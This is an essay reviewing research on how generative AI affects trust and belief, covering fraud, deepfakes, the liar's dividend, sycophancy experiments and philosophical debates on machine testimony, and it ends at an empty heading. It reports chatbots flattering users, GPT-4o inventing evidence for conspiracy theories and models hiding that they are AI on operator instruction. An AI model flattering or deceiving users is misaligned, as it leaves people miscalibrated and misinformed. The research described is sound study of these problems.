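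Binder answers the objection about attention better than Linch does, because people seek out useful advice. They would readily listen to a chatbot that helped them cut their energy bill, even if its operator earned a commission on the new contract. But Binder's argument applies only where the user's and the operator's interests overlap, so it gives less reason to expect that AI could talk people into voting against their own interests, unless it first won their trust with good advice and then misused that trust.

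Simon and Tadepalli have the better evidence about political influence so far. But low engagement reflects how people use chatbots now, and that could change even if the models don't improve. Velez and colleagues themselves expect more opportunities for persuasion as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives.

### Why fraud is different

A fraudster can make money at success rates that would make a political campaign fail. A scam that costs 5 cents per person approached and takes $5,000 from each victim would break even if one person in 100,000 paid. A political message with the same success rate would win over only 1,300 of 130 million adults.

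The average effect on a population is therefore a poor measure of the harm fraud does. One victim in 100,000 people is far too few to show up in a survey of beliefs, but each victim may have lost their savings. Total losses are a better measure, but an agency that uses them to judge AI's effect has to decide which losses to attribute to AI.

If the agency counts only complaints in which the victim mentions AI, it will miss victims who never suspected AI was involved. That could be a large group, because people are poor at recognising cloned voices and machine-written text. The count may also include some victims who wrongly blame AI for a human impostor.

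If the agency counts every fraud in which criminals used AI, the total could be far too high. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT daily, so almost everything their operations stole would count as an AI-related loss, even though similar operations were stealing money before they had ChatGPT.

The loss that AI causes is the difference between what criminals take with it and what they would have taken without it. The phishing test at the German university made this comparison for clicks. To make it for money, investigators would need to compare similar criminal operations before and after they adopted AI, and account for any change in the number of people they approached. A model can increase total losses without making each approach more convincing if it lets the same staff contact ten times as many people.

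## Over-trust, general distrust and the loss of calibration

Fakes can make people doubt true claims, as well as lose money by believing false ones. For example, a father who has read about cloned voices may hang up on a daughter who really has crashed her car.

A hearer can be wrong to trust a claim or wrong to doubt it. Surveys of how much people trust the news or chatbots cannot distinguish these two errors. If average trust falls, people may have stopped believing false claims, true ones or both.

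### One warning, two outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a messaging service warns its users that AI now fabricates many messages, and the users become less willing to believe any message.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True messages that users accept | 80% | 65% |
| False messages that users accept | 40% | 25% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Correct judgements if 80% of messages are true | 76% | 67% |
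| Correct judgements if 30% of messages are true | 66% | 72% |

D-prime measures the difference, in standard deviations, between how credible true and false messages seem to the hearer, so 0 means the hearer cannot tell them apart. The calculation converts each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the value for false messages from the value for true ones, which gives 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 before the warning and 0.39 − (−0.67) = 1.06 after it. Users can still tell true from false almost exactly as well as before the warning, but they now demand more before they believe any message.

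In this example, the warning helps users only if fewer than half of the messages they receive are true. When 80% are true, the warning mostly makes users reject true messages, and their accuracy falls by 9 percentage points. When 30% are true, it mostly makes them reject false ones, and their accuracy rises by 6 points. The share of messages that users believe falls by 15 points in both cases, so a survey of average trust would not show whether the warning had helped or harmed them.

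Better discrimination would help in both cases. If users learned to accept 84% of true messages and only 16% of false ones, d-prime would rise to about 2, and they would be right 84% of the time whatever the share of false messages.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to believing a fake and doubting something genuine, though one mistake is often more harmful than the other. Someone who doubts a genuine call from the bank loses a few minutes ringing back, while someone who believes a fake one may lose their savings. With flood warnings, however, doubting a genuine one is more dangerous than believing a fake.

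### What users think a model knows

People who rely on a chatbot's explanations tend to overestimate its accuracy and are bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both problems in experiments with 301 Americans (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions from high school to professional exam level.

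The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For the multiple-choice questions, they calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The measure of discrimination was how often confidence was higher for the right answer in a pair of one right and one wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the participants' estimates only 59% to 60%. Under the assumptions behind d-prime, these scores correspond to a d-prime of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the participants. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations failed to convey.

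The evidence on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is stronger than the evidence that they overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 only 50%. People whose expectations came from easier, everyday questions would guess too high. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, so high trust is now closer to being justified. But users have not necessarily become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

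Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. The warning in the example lowers confidence instead, also without helping people tell which answers are correct.

Wording was more useful, as people believed an answer less when its explanation began "I am not sure". To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. Both calibration and discrimination improved.

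The participants still did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can check it elsewhere.

People can also put too much trust in their ability to spot fakes. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), about 1,000 Americans watched 18 silent videos, half of them AI-generated, and judged which were which. More overconfident people were also more willing to share the videos. This correlation doesn't show that overconfidence leads to sharing, because people who enjoy sharing videos may differ in other ways.

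### Flattery and certainty

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how an AI's agreement could mislead even a perfectly rational user. They used the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was only that all three numbers are even.

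Suppose a user guesses that the numbers in a sequence must go up by two, and a chatbot responds with another example, 8-10-12. If the guess is right, every possible example goes up by two. If the real rule is "any even numbers", assume that one in ten does. A user who thinks 8-10-12 was chosen at random will give it a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the guess, and a second example of the same kind will raise the combined ratio to 100. But the chatbot picked both examples because they fitted the guess, and it could have done so under either rule, so their real likelihood ratio is 1.

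Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. A user has some evidence, d₀, and states a hypothesis, choosing each one as often as its current probability warrants. The chatbot then draws a new example, d₁, from those the stated hypothesis predicts. If the user applies Bayes' rule as though the example came from the world, then for every hypothesis h the expected result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

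The proof works because the probability of the example, averaged over the hypotheses users might state, equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The average belief across many users ends up where it started. But each user becomes increasingly certain of a hypothesis if the chatbot keeps supplying examples of it, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

In the experiment, 557 people made three guesses and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1 supplied the next two examples.

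| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the model without special instructions became more confident, though almost none of them found the rule. People who saw random examples dropped out more often, but the difference is probably too small to explain a gap this large. The puzzle is artificial, however, because chatbots usually answer ordinary questions with facts as well as examples that suit the user.

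Other experiments tested flattery in conversations about people's own lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a model that either took their side or did not. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and thought its answers were better. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also report that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

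These results do not show that the flattered people were miscalibrated, because nobody established who was in the right in their conflicts. An accompanying experiment with 804 people came closer to showing this, because it used invented versions of disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer, and those who read a flattering reply judged themselves about 2 points more in the right than those who read an unflattering one. But both experiments compared a flattering AI with an unflattering one, so they don't show how either compares with no AI.

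Political conversations gave similar results. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short chats with flattering models made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chats with disagreeable models did the reverse. One-sided facts caused the change in views, and praise mainly made the chats more enjoyable. Participants considered the flattering models unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. As with the chatbots that misled people about conspiracy theories, users were poor judges of how fairly the AI was treating them.

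*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fear that ordinary chatbots entrench people's views. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final decision, they chatted with an ordinary chatbot, with one instructed to support their leaning, or with none.

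The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between users who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap should have widened if people took what the chatbot said at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions expected it to.

On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The smaller gap alone would not show that decisions got better, because people who were right to begin with could have moved towards those who were wrong. Confidence rose too, and the improved accuracy gave people at least some reason for it on those questions. On questions of taste or morality, there is no way to check whether the added confidence was justified.

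With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user, and the gap between the groups was about the same as with no chat. The flattery cancelled the benefit of advice but did not widen the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models. All were sycophantic, though less so than the flattering chatbot, and the newer models were no more sycophantic than those from 2024.

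Differences in how much independent information the chatbot gave can explain most of the conflict between these results. In the number puzzle, the examples added nothing to the user's own guess. In the 30 decisions, almost four in ten considerations went against the user, and the gap shrank more in conversations where the AI stated more facts. People who expect flattery can also discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which fits this explanation, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

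Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage when people's identity is at stake, as it may be in politics or personal quarrels. Even there, evidence that ordinary chatbots do harm is limited, since by their account the political experiments found no effect from standard models, only from models instructed to flatter or disagree.

### Arguing back less

People may question a chatbot too little for reasons other than flattery. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view.

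People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people said AI either could not hold a real opinion or had a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

The best time for exercise is partly a matter of taste, so these experiments do not show that anyone came to believe something false. But raising objections is one of the main ways to test a claim. A listener who asks "but what about shift workers?" finds out whether the speaker has an answer. If people raise fewer objections whether the AI is right or wrong, they will probably accept more true claims and more false ones, which is the opposite of the warning's effect in the example. Nobody seems to have tested this with claims known to be true or false.

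Tomaino's result also complicates the case for telling people they are talking to a machine. Disclosure may put some people on their guard, but may also make them less inclined to argue.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that recordings can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

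In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) looked for this effect in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed political opponents. The rest saw no response.

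After a written report of the scandal, either kind of statement claiming that the story was fake raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, including among supporters of the other party. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

The politician's denial mostly failed against video. It had an effect in only one of four tests, when the politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The comparison between text and video is not quite fair, because the politician simply denied the written story but claimed that the video was a deepfake. Still, the liar's dividend began as a worry about deepfakes, and in these experiments it appeared mainly with written stories.

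The benefit politicians get from claiming that something is fake may not depend on generative AI. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared this claim with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim earned more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations. It also earned 0.06 more than the denial, but that difference could be due to chance. Politicians denied things long before they could blame AI, though a plain denial may also work better now that people know about fakes.

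The evidence on belief is mixed too. In three experiments, a politician's claim that a scandal was fake had no significant effect on whether people believed the scandal. In another, which used a clearer question about whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024, they showed a German-language sample of 182 people, mostly students, one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

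The results may differ because people had become readier to doubt video by 2024. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and familiar material seems more believable. The comparison groups differ as well. A politician who apologises admits to the drunkenness, and that admission may account for much of the 1.2-point difference. In a statistical analysis of the German data, doubts about the video account for only 0.2 points. The experiment had no group that saw no response, so it cannot show that the lie did better than silence.

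### Warnings and trust in the news

Honest people can also spread doubt when they warn about fakes. In two survey experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. This made these participants more likely to call real videos fake, but no better at spotting manipulated ones. The invented example has the same pattern, in which a warning moves the threshold for belief without changing the ability to tell real from fake. Grohmann and colleagues review work on misinformation in general that also suggests awareness of the threat can make accurate information seem less credible.

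Some warnings can still be useful despite these results. Warning viewers that a particular video is fake gives them information about that video, whereas telling them that fakes exist doesn't help them identify which videos are fake. General warnings may also be worthwhile where fakes are common or where believing them would do serious harm.

Evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in the news as a whole is weaker. Later work, including *Beyond Credibility*, usually cites a study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), who showed about 2,000 people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people unsure what to believe but did not deceive significantly more of them, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The researchers randomised which version people saw but not how unsure they felt, so distrustful people may simply have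 been quicker to feel unsure.

False claims of fakery had no detectable effect on trust in the media in any of the American experiments that compared them with silence, whether the scandal was in text or video. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of fakery than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the media got the story right, so it may have raised trust. The German experiment found no difference between a claim of fakery and an apology. People who thought the genuine clip was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust could have come first.

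### Recordings as a check on testimony

Philosophers disagree about how much a society loses when recordings become easy to fake. Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support testimony in two ways. They correct it when a witness is wrong or lying, as when a tape contradicts an official's account of a meeting. They also regulate it in advance, because speakers who know that a recording might exist have a reason to be careful and honest. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, both supports weaken, and speakers would have less reason to be careful and honest even in conversations that nobody recorded.

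Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), explains this loss in terms of information. A video carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability, so it carries less when such videos often appear without the event. Voice cloning caused the same kind of loss in the hypothetical phone call, where it cut the likelihood ratio of a familiar voice from 90 to 1.5. Viewers who know that fakes are common avoid being deceived by them but also learn much less from genuine videos, so on Fallis's account deepfakes can do harm without fooling anyone.

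Keith Raymond Harris replies in *Video on Demand* (2021) that a video's evidential force has always depended on its source as well as its content. Viewers would doubt even a realistic clip from a dubious source, but they can go on learning from video if they trust the right sources. In Fallis's terms, a video from an unknown source may now carry little information, while one from a broadcaster that checks its footage could still carry a great deal. Harris worries more that a deepfake can leave viewers with unpleasant associations about the person it shows, even when they know it is fake.

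Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), objects to treating deepfakes as a break with the past. People have manipulated photographs and recordings for as long as these have existed. In his view, recordings were reliable because of the social practices around them, including norms about how people make and share them, and those practices can adapt. He also thinks talk of an apocalypse makes a social problem look like a purely technical one and distracts from people whom deepfakes already harm, such as women depicted in fake pornography.

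Harris and Habgood-Coote are right that viewers need not become helpless, but in their replies they concede part of Rini's point. Rini valued recordings because people could use them to check testimony. If a recording is only as trustworthy as whoever supplies it, it becomes more like another piece of testimony. This matters little to a large broadcaster but much more to a tenant whose only evidence against a landlord is a clip on her phone, because she has no reputation to back it up. Clips from several bystanders could still support one another, provided that viewers can establish that the bystanders are unconnected.

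The experiments address only part of this dispute. In 2021 and 2022, politicians' denials mostly failed to discredit video, so people could still use recordings to correct testimony at that time. Nobody seems to have measured whether public figures now speak less carefully because they could call a recording fake, as Rini's second argument predicts.

### Is trust eroding over the long run?

It is still an inference that generative AI lastingly erodes trust or its calibration, because the experiments on flattery, warnings and false claims of fakery measured people within minutes of a short exposure. Schiff and colleagues leave open whether repeated claims of fakery would wear down trust in the media. Their null results may partly reflect how low that trust already was, since only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claim said they trusted the media.

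The inference could be wrong in either direction. Many small doubts might add up, or people might get used to fakes and learn which sources to rely on, as Habgood-Coote expects. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment provides slight evidence, from frequent AI users, that experience can help.

To measure whether people are getting worse at telling true material from false, researchers would have to test comparable groups every year on a new mix of both and record how much of each they accepted. Existing surveys of trust measure only a general attitude. Even a steady fall in trust in video would not show that people had become worse at judging it, because careful viewers should trust an unfamiliar video less if fakes become more common.

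## When it is appropriate to believe a machine

Surveys and experiments can show that people trust chatbots too much or too little on average, but a person reading an answer has to decide whether to believe that particular answer. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors but got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. The diagnosis's accuracy does not settle whether she should have believed it when she read it.

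If an 18th doctor had told her the same thing, she could have relied on the doctor's testimony. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can give testimony.

### The case against machine testimony

When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most readers would call the sentence true. On an orthodox view in the philosophy of language, however, words mean something only if a speaker intends something by them, and a chatbot probably has no such intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's output can still be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot asserts anything. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts, according to an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026).

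A true sentence is not yet testimony, since the wind could scratch one in the sand. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three premises behind the view that chatbots cannot testify. Any one of them would be enough:

1. A testifier has to intend to tell somebody something, and a chatbot has no intentions.
2. A testifier has to be answerable for the truth of the statement. When a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user, but not the computer.
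3. A testifier has to be someone a hearer can trust, which is more than relying on them. People can betray trust, whereas a broken lift only lets its passengers down.

Freiman agrees that chatbots lack all three features, but replies that the premises come from theories built around human speakers. Some of those theories already count private diaries, such as Sylvia Plath's, as testimony, although the writer did not mean anyone to read them. Hearers can also trust the people and institutions behind a chatbot and hold them responsible, much as someone who trusts a bridge is trusting its engineers.

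He therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". Output belongs to this category if it states or implies a claim, an AI generated it with no human directly involved, and a hearer experiences it much like a person's words. A defibrillator's instruction to a bystander to attach the pads does not qualify, because somebody wrote it in advance. A text message from a phone owner's brother does not qualify when the phone reads it out, because it is the brother's own testimony.

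Freiman needs the diary example to show that a testifier can do without a mind, but it shows only that a testifier can do without an audience. Plath may not have meant to inform anyone, but she had experiences and beliefs, and her diary is evidence because she wrote them down. A more serious problem is that for a hearer to gain knowledge through AI-testimony, the claim has to be true, but Freiman's definition does not require the system to be reliable. Taken literally, the definition would count a chatbot's lucky guess as a source of knowledge.

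Álvarez and Espinosa use another argument against machine testimony, from the philosopher Bernard Williams. People can say what they do not believe, but Williams held that a machine whose output does not match its internal state has simply broken down, so it cannot be insincere. Billy Wheeler similarly holds that a testifier must be able to deceive or withhold information as the situation requires. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT could do this.

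That doubt is harder to maintain now. GPT-4o invented evidence for conspiracy theories when its instructions allowed it to, and later rebutted the same claims one by one. Many models also hide that they are AI when an operator tells them to. None of these models was malfunctioning. They seem to pass Wheeler's test, but this does not show that they have beliefs or that anyone could hold them responsible.

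### An instrument, a reporter or something new

One alternative is to treat a chatbot's answer like the reading on a thermometer. According to Ernest Sosa, a person is justified in believing an instrument only if it is reliable in the situation and they have some reason to assume so, such as its past results or another person's word. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, takes this approach to scientific AI, treating it as measuring equipment that has learned from data.

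Iizuka argues that an instrument needs to be stable rather than accurate. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to work out the right time. ChatGPT was similarly useful for translating philosophy into Japanese. It often mistranslated technical terms such as "reliabilism", but the same few wrong words kept appearing, so an experienced user could correct them.

Iizuka would classify beliefs by what the hearer does with an output. Someone who takes it at face value treats its source as a testifier, and someone who uses it to work out something else treats the source as an instrument. People sometimes treat one another as instruments. In a famous and possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares and concluded that it was time to sell.

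Unlike a clock, which shows everyone the same time, a sycophantic chatbot gives answers that depend partly on what the user seems to want. The chatbot's owner can also change it overnight. A user can correct for a known error only while the error stays the same.

At the UC Irvine conference, Ted Mark compared a language model to a reporter. On this view, the model can tell a hearer what an expert would say, and the hearer may believe the claim if four conditions hold. The expert must be an authority on the subject and must have made the claim in some statement. The model must report the content of such statements reliably, and the hearer must be justified in believing that it does. This would explain how a system with no medical beliefs could pass on medical knowledge, just as a receptionist can read out a diagnosis without understanding it.

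But a receptionist who passes on a diagnosis knows whose it is, while a model may not retain the source of what it repeats. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said what, their exact words or later reasons for doubt. A model might therefore repeat the usual advice about a drug without having retained the fact that the researchers behind it withdrew their study. The reporter view also leaves out results that no expert has stated, so a model's new proof could be correct and checkable yet fail Mark's second condition.

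John Greco suggested at the same conference that no single model may fit every technology. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises the search for new categories, including Freiman's, because it does little to settle when people should rely on AI. Bell would instead reason about AI as if it were a human testifier, while noting where the comparison fails.

### When the classification matters

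Bell's complaint is fair for some theories of testimony but not for others.

| View | If the output is testimony | If it is an instrument reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | The hearer needs independent reasons to think the source reliable | The same |
| Anti-reductionism | The hearer may believe it unless there is reason for doubt | The hearer needs reasons to think the source reliable |
| Assurance view | The hearer needs somebody's assurance, which a chatbot cannot give | The hearer has only evidence |

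The classification hardly matters to a reductionist. The harder problem is finding reasons for belief that do not rest on testimony, because most of what users know about a chatbot's accuracy comes from tests published by other people. They have the same problem when they rely on a doctor's degree certificate, which is also testimony.

The classification matters most to an anti-reductionist. Reid argued that we can trust testimony by default because people naturally tend to tell the truth. That reason does not simply carry over to a language model, because post-training and an operator's instructions change its output. Iizuka reports a different defence by the philosopher Adam Carter, who suggested that users can believe ChatGPT by default because they can filter out its false statements.

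Iizuka tests this idea with a simple formula. If a is the share of outputs that are true, and b is the probability that the hearer judges any given output correctly, then the share of the hearer's resulting beliefs that are true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a source is right 60% of the time and a hearer judges 90% of its outputs correctly, 93% of the beliefs the hearer forms from it are true. But the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were much worse judges. Their d-prime of 0.3 to 0.4 corresponds to judging about 57% of answers correctly, if they were equally good at recognising true and false ones. With the same source, only about two-thirds of their beliefs would be true, and they would also reject 43% of the true answers. Carter's defence therefore works best for people who already know the subject well.

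On the assurance view, a hospital could provide the assurance that a chatbot cannot by publishing the chatbot's answers under its own name and accepting responsibility for them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* makes the related point that review and correction can apply once a person or institution takes up an output.

Whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony or as an instrument's reading affects what a hearer should do in two situations. Someone with no evidence about an unfamiliar chatbot may believe it only if its output is testimony and anti-reductionism is correct. Someone who discovers a regular error will correct for it if they treat the chatbot as an instrument, but will probably stop believing the chatbot if they treat it as a testifier. The classification makes little difference when a hearer has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable and no reason for doubt.

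*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI as a testifier, since they adjust their trust according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's record. But engineers adjust their trust in a pressure gauge in the same way, so this habit is equally consistent with treating AI as an instrument.

### Why familiar checks work badly

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) examines five ways people judge claims they find online and concludes that all five work badly for chatbot output.

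One way to decide whether to believe a claim is to trust an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it models only what people say and has no independent model of the world. Another way is to judge whether the writer sounds like an expert, but this fails because chatbots can imitate expert style.

Judging whether the content is plausible works a little better, because it can at least expose nonsense. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it attributed the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, even though Popper and Lewis do not appear in the name. Plausible answers are harder to judge. A person usually indicates whether they are guessing, but Magnus holds that a chatbot's timid or confident wording is unrelated to the claim it makes.

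People also test a source on subjects they already know and, if it does well, trust it on others. This is sensible with a human expert, since it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the hearer's did. ChatGPT, however, could give a good account of a widely discussed argument about risk in science and then get the related but obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis completely wrong. The problem may be systematic, because ordinary hearers mostly know about subjects that many people have written about, and these are also the subjects best covered in a model's training text. A test on familiar subjects would then make the chatbot look more reliable than it is on unfamiliar ones.

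The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. If they were trained on much the same text, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Some of these objections are out of date. Magnus was writing about chatbots that could not look anything up, but many current ones search the web and link to pages that readers can open. The objection to authority was also too strong from the start. Passengers sensibly rely on a railway timetable, which has no concern for truth, because the people who maintain it care whether it is accurate. And Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance, which would be surprising if the models had no information about the truth of their output.

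Magnus is more convincing about reliability. A single accuracy figure for "chatbots" would mean little, because accuracy depends on the system, the version, the subject and even the wording of the question. Evidence that a system is reliable therefore has to be about that system and the kind of question being asked.

### Whether AI resembles an expert

Most patients cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning, yet they sensibly believe the diagnosis. Some philosophers infer that people should also believe an accurate AI system, even if they cannot understand how it works.

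According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Éloïse Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) disputes the inference that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust from non-experts because both are partly opaque "black boxes". In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy between experts and AI is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case, in which something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

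The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it gives less support to blind trust. A patient can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but other cardiologists can, and they can question the diagnosis and report a careless colleague. The patient is relying on them too. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, its users have no such experts to rely on.

*Of Opaque Oracles* attributes a version of this worry to Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that nobody could be trusted to understand everything such a system has learned in training. The paper offers AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. It argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 if trustworthy researchers have tested it and found it reliable for the purpose. This answers Koskinen where researchers can compare predictions with measured results. Biologists still have to trust the people who did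 the testing.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI cannot have real expertise because expertise requires understanding. Whether an AI understands may not matter to someone who only wants the right answer, but it matters more to a doctor who has to decide whether the answer still holds for an unusual patient.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) addresses the separate question of how much weight to give an accurate system. "Preemptionism" is the view that people should replace their own reasons with an authority's verdict. The argument for it is that users who mix in their own judgement risk making the result worse if the system is right more often than they are. Lange objects that the system may not have considered everything the user knows, and that an opaque system gives the user no reasons to replace their own.

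Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the output is one reason among others. In practice, the user defers to a reliable system unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

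A doctor who knows that the shadow on an X-ray is an old injury missing from the records can therefore overrule a system that is usually more accurate. In ordinary cases, none of the exceptions applies and the user simply defers to the system, so Lange's advice comes close to preemptionism. The list has no separate exception for a system whose owner wants the user to believe something.

### Testing the conditions for reliance

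Lange's exceptions and the earlier arguments suggest five conditions for appropriate reliance: the system is reliable on the subject, the hearer has evidence of this, the hearer would respond to signs of error, checking is possible, and the source has no hidden aim. Whether each is necessary depends partly on what "appropriate" means. It can mean that the belief is well enough connected with the truth to count as knowledge, or that the hearer was as careful as the situation required. The two usually go together, but not always.

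An expert user can get mostly true beliefs from an unreliable source. Iizuka's examples are a fast clock, which is wrong by a known amount, and a filtering formula, which is wrong 40% of the time. The source therefore need not be reliable, but the whole process that leads from its output to the user's belief must be. For a user with no special knowledge who takes answers at face value, that process is as reliable as the source.

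Philosophers disagree most about whether the hearer needs evidence that the source is reliable. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet "reliabilist" standards for knowledge, which concern how dependably a process produces true beliefs, but fail "internalist" ones, which concern the reasons a believer can give. A six-year-old who learns the distance to the Moon from a reliable chatbot seems to know it without any evidence about chatbots. Adults should meet a higher standard, because they know that reliable and unreliable systems look alike, and they can often find out which kind they are using.

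Responding to signs of error is the hardest condition to give up. Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that a hearer with an unanswered reason for doubt should not simply believe. *Caveat usor* (2023) holds that even trust in a well-designed AI system should come with vigilance, because any judgement that a source is trustworthy can be wrong. A vigilant user would stop at a contradiction, an odd dose or a dead link, but would not have to check every answer.

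People can reasonably believe a machine's claim without being able to check it themselves. For example, someone with a snake bite and a failing phone signal can reasonably follow a well-tested system's advice. But there can only be evidence that the system is reliable if someone could have checked its answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes falsifiability among the properties of a trustworthy AI, along with competence and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour.

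A hidden aim does harm when it would change the answer or what the answer leaves out. It does no harm if, for example, a company secretly hopes to win customers with good medical advice and so makes the advice as accurate as it can. The condition for believing a source should therefore be that it would not have given the same answer if that answer had been false. An aim the hearer knows about can do the same harm, but the hearer can allow for it.

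### Four cases

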